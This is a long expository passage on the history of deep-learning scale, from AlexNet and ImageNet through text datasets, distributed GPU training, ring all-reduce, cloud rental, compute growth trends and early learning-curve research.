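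*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters and eight layers. The first five layers are convolutional and the last three are fully connected, meaning that each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The network went through the 1.2 million training images about 90 times, which took five to six days on two GTX 580 GPUs. At peak speed, the GPUs would have performed about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time. Training GPT-3 took at least 200,000 times as many.

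Krizhevsky used two cards because the network was too big for one GTX 580, even the version with 3 gigabytes of memory instead of the usual 1.5. He put half of the filters in each convolutional layer on each card. To limit the traffic between the cards, he had the filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers take input only from their own card. The third layer and the fully connected layers took input from both. Compared with a network on one card that had half as many filters in each convolutional layer, the split network reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points and took slightly less time to train.

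Even 1.2 million pictures were too few for a network of this size. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so all the labels together carried about 12 million bits, but the network had 60 million parameters to set. The Toronto team limited overfitting in two main ways. They trained on random patches of each picture, often mirrored, which multiplied the number of different training examples by 2,048, although many were nearly the same. They also used dropout, a method Hinton's group had recently developed, which switches off a random half of the neurons in a layer for each training example. A neuron then cannot rely on particular other neurons, so it has to learn something that is useful in combination with many different ones.

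AlexNet won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole of ImageNet. Without those two, the error was 16.4%. A single network trained only on the contest's pictures had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won easily. Adding a layer and training first on all 15 million ImageNet pictures lowered a single network's error to 16.6%.

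AlexNet was similar in design to the networks Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s to read handwriting. Understanding AI compares it with a network LeCun described in 1998, which had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. AlexNet had only one more layer but a thousand times as many parameters. LeCun had neither the chips nor enough labelled pictures to train a network of that size.

### Would deep networks have won without ImageNet?

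AlexNet would almost certainly not have succeeded without ImageNet, as Understanding AI claims. Before ImageNet, most sets of labelled pictures had tens of thousands of images. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and overfitted even on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, so it would have been hopeless on 50,000. In an epilogue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues called the labelled dataset the "essential missing ingredient". It's less clear that deep learning as a whole needed ImageNet, because deep networks were already beating other methods in speech recognition.

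A speech recogniser of the 2000s had two main parts. One modelled how sounds follow each other. The other took a slice of the recording, a fraction of a second long, and estimated how well it matched each of the small pieces that make up speech sounds. In 2009, Hinton's group replaced the second part with a deep network that had up to eight hidden layers of a few thousand neurons each.

Speech researchers already had recordings with written transcripts, and an older recogniser could match each slice of sound to part of the transcript, so they did not need large numbers of people to label the data. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, explain that the new networks learned from these automatically produced labels. They also describe a first stage of training that used no labels, in which each layer learned to model the patterns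 in the layer below.

Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) recall in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that the first result, from the 2009 network, was only slightly better than that of the best earlier system on TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences. (This is Li Deng of Microsoft, not Jia Deng of the ImageNet team.) But the two systems made different kinds of mistakes, which encouraged Microsoft to look further into deep networks. Over the next three years, researchers tried deep networks on five harder tasks with large vocabularies. The networks did well against carefully tuned older systems on all five, and on some they beat the best previous results by a large margin. Groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM wrote the 2012 article together before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, so some of the richest companies in computing had started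 to use deep networks without any help from ImageNet.

Hsu notes that a GPU-trained deep network from Cireşan's group won four image-recognition contests in 2011. But the datasets were small, and most vision researchers took little notice. Many thought vision systems had to be designed by hand. Krizhevsky and colleagues mention that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so supposedly gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

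The ImageNet contest was much harder to dismiss because all the teams' programs had to label the same test pictures, and the organisers kept the right answers secret. Even without the two networks that had trained on extra pictures, AlexNet's lead was several times larger than the previous year's progress. Some experienced researchers were still unconvinced when Krizhevsky presented the results in Florence in October 2012, but most of the field changed its methods within a year or two. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the three previous contests combined, and the great majority used deep convolutional networks. The winning error rate fell to 11.7% that year and to 6.7% in 2014.

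*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) argues that a large labelled dataset would not have driven this progress without a shared contest. The evidence from 2009 to 2012 mostly supports this, since ImageNet received little attention until people competed on it. But the contest produced little in its first two years, so progress also depended on the right entrant. *Academic competitions* (2023), a survey of machine learning contests, gives the ImageNet contest less credit, describing it as a catalyst and a good place to test ideas but not the cause of the technical advances.

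Without ImageNet, image recognition would probably still have changed, but a few years later than it did. Mechanical Turk was open to anyone, search engines were full of pictures, and companies such as Google had huge private collections. COCO, a dataset of 328,000 pictures with 2.5 million outlined objects, came out in 2014, although its makers had ImageNet's example to follow. But nobody else seems to have been working on a carefully checked collection of comparable size in 2008. More than one company was making powerful graphics chips and several groups were running neural networks on them, whereas ImageNet depended much more on one person, who kept going when her colleagues advised her to stop.

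### Text comes with its own labels

Training a language model requires no labellers because the model learns to predict the next token, which is already in the text. An article of 1,000 tokens provides nearly 1,000 training examples. Researchers call this self-supervised training.

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, each of which served as a label. If people had supplied that many labels at the rate Li assumed for ImageNet, with three people checking each one, the work would have taken about 14,000 years of one person's time.

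Having so many free labels also reduced the risk of overfitting. AlexNet had about 50 parameters for every training picture and trained on the full set 90 times. GPT-3 was nearly 3,000 times larger, but it had more training tokens than parameters, and it trained on most of its text no more than once.

In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft studied how a program could learn to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". In well-edited text the writer has usually picked the right word, so the program can hide the word, guess it and check the answer without anyone labelling examples by hand. Researchers at the time normally trained such programs on about a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion, from news articles, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and tried four simple learning methods. All four were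 still improving at the largest sizes, and a method that did badly with a million words could overtake the others when it had more. They suggested that the field might do better to spend more money on collecting text and less on inventing algorithms.

### From a billion words to the web

Google had by far the most text. In 2007, Thorsten Brants and colleagues at the company described language models for machine translation built from up to 2 trillion tokens of web pages. These were n-gram models, which contain no neural network. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and the model records how often each sequence occurs. To estimate the probability that "mat" follows "the cat sat on the", a five-word model looks up how often "cat sat on the" was followed by "mat". If it finds no such case, it drops the earliest word and tries again. The largest model held about 300 billion sequences, and the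 translations improved as the team added text.

Google thus had more than six times as many tokens in 2007 as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, but it did not have the computing power to train a neural network on them. Even a network of 100 million parameters, the size that Raina and colleagues trained in 2009, would have needed 1.2 × 10²¹ operations to go through 2 trillion tokens once. A GTX 580, released in 2010, would have taken about 24 years to do this at its peak speed.

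Most researchers had no search engine to supply them with text. In 2006 Google published counts of common word sequences from a trillion words of web text, but counts are not enough to train a model that reads whole passages. In 2013 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, released a common dataset of running text so that people could compare methods fairly. In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, they explained that they chose a billion words as a compromise, large enough to be relevant when data was plentiful and small enough for any researcher to use.

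The benchmark's text came from news articles collected in 2011. According to *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014), it had about 0.8 billion words for training and a vocabulary of 793,471 words. The paper also shows that n-gram models gained little from longer sequences, as measured by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between 60 equally likely words. Lengthening the sequences from five words to eight lowered the perplexity of the best standard method only from 67.6 to 62.9, and raised that of an older method from 79.9 to 83.5. Most eight-word sequences appear only once even in a very large collection, so counts of past sequences are little help in predicting new ones. A neural network can learn that two differently worded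 passages are alike, so it can make better use of long passages.

The benchmark was a poor source of long passages, however, because its makers had put the sentences in random order. A model could learn from it how English sentences work but not how one sentence follows from another. *No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) also found that some of the articles contained harmful text, and that models trained on the benchmark did worse on more recent articles because news dates quickly. For the first GPT model, in 2018, OpenAI instead used a collection of about 7,000 unpublished books, which had roughly as many words as the benchmark but kept the sentences in their original order.

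A much larger source was already available from Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download them for free. Its archive is far bigger than any language model of the 2010s could use, but many of the pages consist of menus, advertisements, repeated text or gibberish. Anyone training on it had to find a way to pick out the good pages, much the same problem Li faced with her search results.

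OpenAI used votes on Reddit, a discussion website, to select web pages for training GPT-2, its 2019 model. Reddit users post links to other pages and vote on each other's posts. OpenAI collected the pages behind every link that had received at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval, which it took as a sign that somebody had found the page interesting, useful or just funny. The 45 million links yielded a little over 8 million documents after OpenAI removed duplicates, or 40 gigabytes of text. At about four bytes per token, that is around 10 billion tokens. OpenAI did not release the collection, which it called WebText, but the method was simple enough to copy, and Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, published a close imitation online the same year.

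WebText was still too small for GPT-3, so OpenAI went back to Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from 2016 to 2019. They trained a simple program to distinguish text resembling WebText and other good sources from ordinary web pages, used it to throw out most of the pages, and removed near-duplicates. This left 570 gigabytes, or about 410 billion tokens. Reddit users' votes thus influenced which web pages went into GPT-3, even pages that nobody had ever posted on Reddit. Common Crawl supplied 60% of the text the model trained on. The rest came from a larger version of WebText, two collections of books, and Wikipedia.

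| Text collection | Year of publication or use | Approximate size | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banko and Brill's collection | 2001 | 1 billion words | Microsoft |
| Google's web text for translation | 2007 | 2 trillion tokens | Google |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | 2013 | 0.8 billion words | Anyone |
| WebText | 2019 | 10 billion tokens | OpenAI, though others soon copied it |
| Filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3 | 2020 | 410 billion tokens | OpenAI, but the unfiltered pages were open to anyone |

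By 2019, therefore, access to text gave no single organisation much of an advantage. Google had had plenty for years, and a university group could download more than it could afford to train on. Cleaning the text took skill but cost far less than the chips.

### What language models owe to ImageNet

ImageNet affected language models mainly by changing what people worked on and what companies paid for. None of its pictures went into GPT-3, and its labels would have been useless for predicting text. Li and Deng list the return of neural networks among the project's unexpected outcomes, since they had built the dataset to improve object recognition and had no particular method in mind.

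Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company in order to sell it, and Google bought it for 44 million dollars within months of the contest. Sutskever had entered the contest because he expected neural networks to improve with more data, and the result publicly confirmed this. He worked at Google for a few years before helping to found OpenAI. AlexNet made Nvidia's GPUs the standard equipment for training neural networks, which gave Nvidia a commercial reason to design chips for this work.

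Language models also use at least one technique from the contest. ResNet, which won in 2015 with an error of 3.57%, used residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Each layer then only has to learn a correction to its input, and gradients can pass back through many layers without shrinking to almost nothing. Microsoft researchers used these connections to train networks with more than a hundred layers. The transformer has them around each of its main steps, and a model with 96 layers, such as GPT-3, would be very hard to train without them.

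Some of the money and people would have come to neural networks anyway. Google, Microsoft and IBM already had teams working on deep networks for speech, and speech recognition is closer to language modelling than object recognition is. But better speech recognition alone might have looked like progress in one specialised field. Hsu points out that success with images as well suggested deep learning could be a general method. Investors had more reason to fund a general method than a better speech recogniser.

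## How did training spread over thousands of chips, and who could get them?

AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards in a student's bedroom. Training GPT-3 within a few months took more than a thousand GPUs at once, which were expensive and also hard to coordinate. All the chips work on the same set of parameters, so they must exchange results after every small step of training, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for the others. Between 2012 and 2020, engineers learned to keep these waits short, mostly with methods from supercomputing. In the same years, renting the machines by the hour became normal, which helped people who could afford the rent but had no data centre.

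### Copying a network or cutting it up

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the network and takes a share of each batch of training examples. It runs the forward and backward passes on its share to compute a gradient for every parameter. The gradients differ between GPUs because the examples differ, so the GPUs exchange and average them, then all make the same change to their parameters. The copies stay identical, and the result is the same as if a single GPU had processed the whole batch.

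Data parallelism fails when the network is too big for one GPU's memory. Engineers then use model parallelism, in which each GPU holds only part of the network and all of them work on the same examples. One GPU may hold the early layers and pass its outputs to another that holds the later ones. Or several GPUs may share a layer, each computing the outputs of some of its neurons, as Krizhevsky did with AlexNet. The GPUs send each other less data than in data parallelism, but they have to send it at every layer where the network is cut, on both the forward and backward passes, so even short delays add up.

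### A thousand machines at Google, three at Stanford

*Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) described DistBelief, Google's software for training one network on thousands of ordinary servers. Google already owned the servers, and the researchers had doubts about GPUs, which lost much of their speed when a model didn't fit in their memory (then usually less than 6 gigabytes).

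DistBelief used both kinds of parallelism. It could split one copy of a network across several machines, though the benefit depended on how the neurons were connected. A speech network with 42 million parameters, in which every neuron took input from the whole layer below, ran 2.2 times as fast on eight machines as on one. Adding more machines slowed it down because they spent too long exchanging data. An image network with 1.7 billion parameters, in which each neuron took input from only a small patch of the layer below, ran more than 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one, but most of the added capacity was still wasted.

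Google also ran many copies of a network at once. A group of machines called the parameter server kept the current parameters. Each copy fetched them, computed gradients from its own examples and sent the gradients back without waiting for the other copies, so a slow or broken machine did not delay the others. But the gradients were usually a little out of date when they arrived, because other copies had changed the parameters in the meantime. Dean and colleagues had little theory to suggest that this was safe, but they found that it worked remarkably well, especially when each parameter had its own step size. With enough machines, the speech network reached a given accuracy in less than a tenth of the time it took on one GPU.

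Google's 2012 cat experiment used 16,000 CPU cores across 1,000 machines. The next year, a Stanford group trained networks of about the same size on three machines.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had also worked on DistBelief, led the group. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* explains why copying the network onto many GPUs would not have worked. A network with 250 million parameters has a gigabyte of gradients, and sending them to another machine over ordinary Ethernet takes at least eight seconds, while a GPU of the time could compute the gradients for an image in milliseconds. So the group used model parallelism, dividing each picture into a grid and giving each GPU the neurons that dealt with one part of it. A GPU then needed data from the others mainly for neurons near the edges of its part. The group linked its servers with InfiniBand, which was common in supercomputers and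 could carry up to 7 gigabytes a second.

Each server had four GTX 680 gaming cards. Three servers could train a network with over a billion parameters in a couple of days, and all 16 could train one with 11.2 billion in about three days. In *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, said 12 GPUs had done the work of 2,000 CPUs, which fits three servers with four cards each. Wired estimated that Google's equipment had cost about $1 million and Stanford's about $20,000, according to The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013). The $20,000 probably covers only the three servers, since the 64 cards in all 16 would alone have cost more than $30,000.

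The giant network did worse than a smaller one, however. The group looked for single neurons that responded to particular objects and tested how well each could tell pictures of its object from other pictures. In a network with 1.8 billion parameters, the best neuron for faces was right 88.2% of the time and the best one for cats 73.0%. In the giant network, which had 11.2 billion, the figures were 86.5% and 69.4%. Guessing would have scored 64.7%. The researchers thought that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

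The Stanford network may also have needed far more training. Each card could do roughly 10¹² operations a second, so 64 of them could do at most 1.7 × 10¹⁹ in three days. GPT-3 had about 16 times as many parameters but took about 19,000 times as much computation. A university group could build a network with billions of parameters by 2013, but years passed before anyone trained one enough to make good use of them.

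### Passing gradients around a ring

Later systems went back to data parallelism, with a better way to average the gradients. The obvious way is for all the other GPUs to send their gradients to one GPU, which computes the average and sends it back. For a network with a billion parameters, each GPU's gradients take up 4 gigabytes, at four bytes per parameter. With eight GPUs, the one computing the average has to receive 28 gigabytes at every step and then send out 28 more. With 1,000 GPUs, it would have to receive almost 4,000 gigabytes.

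Ring all-reduce avoids the bottleneck by giving every GPU the same amount to send. The eight GPUs form a ring, in which each sends data only to the neighbour on its right and receives data only from the one on its left. Every GPU divides its 4 gigabytes of gradients into eight pieces of half a gigabyte. The exchange then has two stages:

1. GPU 1 sends its piece 1 to GPU 2, which adds its own piece 1 and sends the sum on to GPU 3, and so on around the ring. At the same time, piece 2 sets out from GPU 2, piece 3 from GPU 3, and likewise for the rest, so every connection is always busy. After seven rounds, each GPU holds the complete sum for one piece.
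2. The finished pieces go around the ring in the same way, except that each GPU now copies what it receives instead of adding to it. After seven more rounds, every GPU has all eight sums. It divides them by eight to get the average.

Each GPU has sent half a gigabyte 14 times, or 7 gigabytes in all. For N GPUs and gradients of size K, the general formula is

data sent by each GPU = 2 × (N − 1) × K ÷ N

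With 16 GPUs, each GPU sends 7.5 gigabytes, and with 1,000, each sends 7.99. However large the ring becomes, no GPU sends more than 8 gigabytes, twice the size of the gradients. But the number of rounds grows, from 14 with eight GPUs to 1,998 with 1,000. Each round begins with a short delay, so very large systems need more complex arrangements than a single ring.

In 2017 Andrew Gibiansky explained the method in a post for the research arm of the Chinese search company Baidu, which also released its code. His example was a language model with 300 million parameters, and so 1.2 gigabytes of gradients. If ten GPUs sent their gradients to one of them at a gigabyte a second, each training step would take 10.8 seconds longer. On Baidu's own cluster, the slowest links carried about 6 gigabytes a second, so a ring would need only 0.4 seconds to move the 2.4 gigabytes. Baidu also overlapped part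 of the transfer with computation. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so the GPUs can exchange that layer's gradients while computing the rest.

One GPU took about 370 milliseconds for each step of this model. Forty GPUs took 650 to 700 milliseconds per step but processed 40 times as many examples, making them 21 to 23 times as fast as one GPU. insideHPC's *Baidu Releases Fast Allreduce Library for Deep Learning* (2017) gives a 31-fold speed-up on 40 GPUs, presumably for a different network.

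Baidu popularised the ring but did not invent it. Gibiansky described it as well known in supercomputing, and cited a 2009 article by Pitch Patarasuk and Xin Yuan for the proof that no method can do the job with less traffic. Nvidia was already presenting NCCL, a library of ring-based routines, in 2015. By then, according to The Next Platform, a news site about large computer systems, Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory had also written its own all-reduce code and was training speech networks on up to 16 GPUs at a time. The laboratory's leaders, Ng, Adam Coates and Bryan Catanzaro, had all worked on the Stanford cluster.

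Other companies soon had their own versions. Engineers at the taxi company Uber built a free software package on Baidu's draft code and then replaced that code with Nvidia's, as they explain in *Horovod* (2018). Preferred Networks, a Japanese company, wrote and tuned another version. Other laboratories would probably have been using rings within a year or two even if Baidu had published nothing.

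The largest systems combine data and model parallelism. In the cluster of 3,072 GPUs that Narayanan and colleagues described in 2021, each server had eight GPUs, which split the matrices of each layer among themselves. This was done within a server because it requires the most frequent communication and the links there are the fastest. A chain of 64 servers held one copy of the 128-layer network, with two layers on each server. Small batches moved down the chain as on an assembly line, so the servers could all work at once. The cluster held six copies, which trained on different examples and averaged their gradients (8 × 64 × 6 = 3,072).

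### Reading the whole text at once

None of these methods could do much about a delay inside the language models of the time. Most were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its state, as a summary of what it has read. It computes each new state from the next token and the previous state, so it can't compute the state after token 500 until it has the state after token 499. A text of 1,024 tokens therefore takes 1,024 steps in sequence, however many GPUs are available, and the backward pass has to go back through them in reverse order.

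More GPUs can process more texts at the same time, and recurrent networks grew large that way. Gibiansky mentions a 2016 language model with over a billion parameters that trained for three weeks on 32 GPUs. But each GPU still worked inefficiently, because a recurrent layer working on 32 texts can use each weight it fetches from memory only 32 times before moving on to the next token.

The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017, has no running state. Each layer takes its input only from the layer below and uses attention to gather information directly from earlier positions in the text. The whole text is available during training, so a layer can process all 1,024 positions in a single pass, with a mask that stops each position from using later tokens. With 32 texts, a GPU can apply each weight to 32,768 tokens in one large matrix multiplication. The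 layers still have to run in order, but GPT-3 has only 96 of them.

Attention compares about 525,000 pairs of tokens in a text of 1,024 tokens, and the number of pairs roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length. A finished model also can't write its tokens in parallel, because it has to produce each one before it can work on the next, so a chatbot's answer appears piece by piece. For training, though, the transformer suited the hardware very well. Vaswani's team trained their best translation model in three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs.

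Transformers also get more out of each operation, and this advantage seems to increase with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and LSTMs, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and measured how much training compute each type needed to reach the same loss. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much as the transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4. The two types follow power laws with different exponents, so the gap widens as compute grows. If these trends continue at larger scales, LSTMs would have needed about 77 times as much compute as transformers at the scale of 2017 models. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the scale the researchers use for 2023, they would need 352 times as much as even an early version of the transformer.

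These ratios count only operations, so they leave out any time the transformer saves by doing them in parallel. The figure of 352 is the least certain, because it is extrapolated far beyond any model the team trained and a small change in the LSTMs' exponent would alter it a lot. Earlier studies disagreed about whether a network's design affects the exponent. Thousands of people have spent years tuning transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs and acknowledge that careful tuning might narrow the gap.

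If the pattern is right, groups with big computers gained the most from the transformer. Google published the design for anyone to use, and it would have helped a laboratory with a few GPUs, but it would have helped one with a thousand far more. Gundlach and colleagues add that such an improvement can look minor in a small experiment, so people without much computing power may not recognise its importance.

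### Renting by the hour

In 2006, Amazon started renting out servers over the internet for ten cents per hour of use. In November 2010 it added machines with two Nvidia GPUs for $2.10 an hour. At their peak, those two GPUs did about two-thirds as many operations a second as Krizhevsky's two, so one full training run of AlexNet would have taken eight or nine days and cost a little over $400. Buying was much cheaper for someone who used the chips constantly, as he did. A year of renting would have cost about $18,000, while a pair of GTX 580s like his cost about $1,000.

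It was also hard to rent a good cluster. The machines Amazon offered in 2010 had network connections of about 1.25 gigabytes a second. At that speed, Baidu's language model would have needed 1.9 seconds to exchange its gradients after each 0.37 seconds of calculation, even with the chips arranged in a ring. The choice improved over the next few years, and Huang could soon list Amazon, IBM and Microsoft among the companies that rented out Nvidia's GPUs. By 2016, anyone with a credit card could rent a few good GPUs.

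Google trained on its own clusters and its own TPU chips, but a newcomer had to rent computing power. OpenAI, then a charity, spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its total expenses, according to its public US tax filing. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its only cloud provider. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer just for OpenAI, with more than 285,000 CPU cores, 10,000 GPUs and a connection of 50 gigabytes a second for each GPU server. Microsoft ranked the machine among the five most powerful in the world.

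A rough calculation shows why OpenAI needed a partner. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 on one V100 would take 288 years, or about 2.5 million hours. At Amazon's price of around $3 an hour for a V100, the training run would have cost about $7.6 million, nearly as much as all the computing OpenAI rented in 2017. Large customers pay less than the list price, but this figure leaves out failed runs and all the smaller experiments that came first. A customer also could not simply order thousands of closely connected V100s for a month.

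The cloud widened access for small projects. A student could test an idea for a few hundred dollars, and a start-up could train a respectable network without building anything. For the largest models, it mainly replaced the need for a data centre with the need for investors. Without rented machines, only a few companies such as Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and Baidu could have trained a model like GPT-3 in 2020, and all of them had other businesses to protect. Renting made it possible for an organisation of little more than a hundred people, if it could find a wealthy backer who believed in the project.

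### Five times more every year

For most of the history of AI, researchers used whatever computers they had. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 important systems going back to 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, about as fast as chips improved. It then doubled every six months or so, which was possible only because researchers used more chips and ran them for longer. Around the end of 2015, a group of systems appeared that took 10 to 100 times as much computation as others of the day, starting with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind laboratory. All came from large corporations, and Sevilla and colleagues presume that bigger budgets explain the jump.

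According to *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI keeps up to date, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 21.3 months | 1.5 times | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2010–2022 | All but the largest | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | Sevilla and colleagues |
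| Late 2015–2022 | The largest | 9.9 months | 2.3 times | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Since 2020 | Leading language models | 5.2 months | 5 times | Epoch AI |

Estimates of how fast training compute grew depend heavily on which systems a researcher counts. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months across 15 systems. Alex Lyzhov later found that growth had almost stopped after 2018. Sevilla and colleagues explain the conflict by separating the largest systems from the rest, but they had only 16 of the largest systems, chose them partly by intuition, and are not confident that the two groups are distinct.

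Lyzhov's argument rested on the fact that GPT-3, the biggest training run of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program and the biggest run of 2017. Google thus had almost enough computing power for GPT-3 three years before OpenAI trained it. The two jobs were not interchangeable, because AlphaGo Zero spent most of its computation on games against itself, which separate machines can play without exchanging much data. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that a shortage of chips kept Google from training a very large language model before 2020.

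Since then, training costs have risen much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold each year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates roughly account for the fivefold annual growth in computation. Leading training runs have also lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. Epoch AI expects this to end around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 1,600 times as many as GPT-3.

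Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is still outside the leading laboratories. By taking a larger share, these laboratories can increase their computing power faster than the supply of chips grows. Once they have most of it, their computing power can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips and builds data centres. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a million American homes, takes around two years to build.

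In China, the main limit is political. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the country's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite pictures, used the heat these could remove to work out how much power the computers inside could draw, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They concluded that the site runs about 113,000 Ascend chips, equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000.

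They estimate that this is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. (Epoch AI's general figures put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100s, which would make the share about 5%.) China has plenty of electricity, and Huawei's site has cost $6.4 billion so far, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Cottier and Bye attribute the gap to American export controls, which have left Huawei behind Nvidia in both chip performance and efficiency. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's chips will provide roughly one twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

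Even so, the Horinger site is enormous by the standards of 2020. At a quarter of its peak speed, it could do the computation to train GPT-3 in a little over two hours. Training Grok 4 would take nearly five months there, and about ten days on Colossus 2 at the same fraction of its peak.

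## What did Baidu measure by 2017?

By 2017 a well-funded laboratory could train one network on dozens or hundreds of GPUs, but nobody could say with much confidence how much a bigger network or more data would improve the result. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, December 2017) gave a partial answer. It measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and found a power law in all four. Researchers had plotted such curves since at least the early 1990s, usually for a single task, and one group had used them to predict the result of a training run before starting it.

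### Three weeks of training, predicted in advance

A learning curve here is a graph of a model's error against the number of training examples. In 1993, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, used such graphs to save computer time at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. They had 60,000 handwritten digits, and training a new network on all of them took three weeks, so they could not try every design. Comparing designs on only 10,000 digits could mislead them, because learning curves can cross. In an example they drew, the design that led at 10,000 digits was no longer the best choice beyond 15,000.

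They assumed instead that a model's error on new examples falls towards a floor:

test error = a + b ÷ nᵅ

Here n is the number of training examples and a is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data. The other two numbers set how far above the floor the model starts (b) and how fast it approaches (α). Error on the training examples themselves moves the other way. A network can memorise a few examples almost perfectly but makes more mistakes as their number grows, so its training error rises towards the same floor:

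training error = a − b ÷ nᵅ

The two errors sum to 2a, and their difference is 2b ÷ nᵅ, a pure power law that plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. A few runs on small samples are enough to estimate a, b and α.

The group tried this on a version of LeNet, one of Yann LeCun's digit-reading networks, with extra filters. From runs on 12,000 digits or fewer, they predicted that the modified network would make less than half as many errors as LeNet once both had trained on all 60,000. They then spent the three weeks training it on the full set. The measured error was close to the prediction, though the extrapolation covered only a fivefold increase in data.

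Theory gave them some support. Physicists had applied statistical mechanics, the mathematics of systems with many interacting parts, to neural networks with many weights and derived power laws in which error falls as the amount of data raised to a power between −0.5 and −1. Estimating a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it gives an exponent of −0.5. With a fair coin, the estimate is off by 4 percentage points on average after 100 tosses and by 0.4 after 10,000, so a hundred times the data gives a tenth of the error. Halving the error takes four times as much data at an exponent of −0.5 and twice as much at −1.

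Cortes and colleagues measured exponents within the predicted range. But they also noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents, meaning slower learning, and no theory at the time explained why.

### Words, speech and 300 million pictures

The billion-word experiment on commonly confused words, *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001), also produced learning curves, which plotted accuracy against the number of words on a scale where each step was a tenfold increase. Hestness and colleagues later judged that the average error in these results followed a power law. They also estimated that the size of two of the programs grew in proportion to the amount of text to the power 0.72, so ten times the text required a program about five times as large.

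Baidu's first curve of error against dataset size came from speech recognition. Andrew Ng's laboratory in Silicon Valley built a recogniser for English and Mandarin, described in *Deep Speech 2* (2015). The English system was trained on 11,940 hours of transcribed recordings. The researchers also trained a network with 68 million parameters on random samples of different sizes from these recordings and counted the words it got wrong.

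| Hours of speech | Word error, ordinary recordings | Word error, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

The researchers described this as a power law in which ten times the data reduces the error by about 40%. That figure is right for the step from 1,200 to 12,000 hours. The step from 120 to 1,200 hours reduced the error by more than half, so the results do not form the straight line that a power law gives on logarithmic axes. The researchers used the same network throughout, and a network of fixed size probably benefits less and less from extra recordings. In a separate test on the full training set, they varied the size of the network. Increasing it from 18 million to 100 million parameters lowered the error on ordinary recordings from 10.6% to 7.8%, but they did not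 fit a formula to these results.

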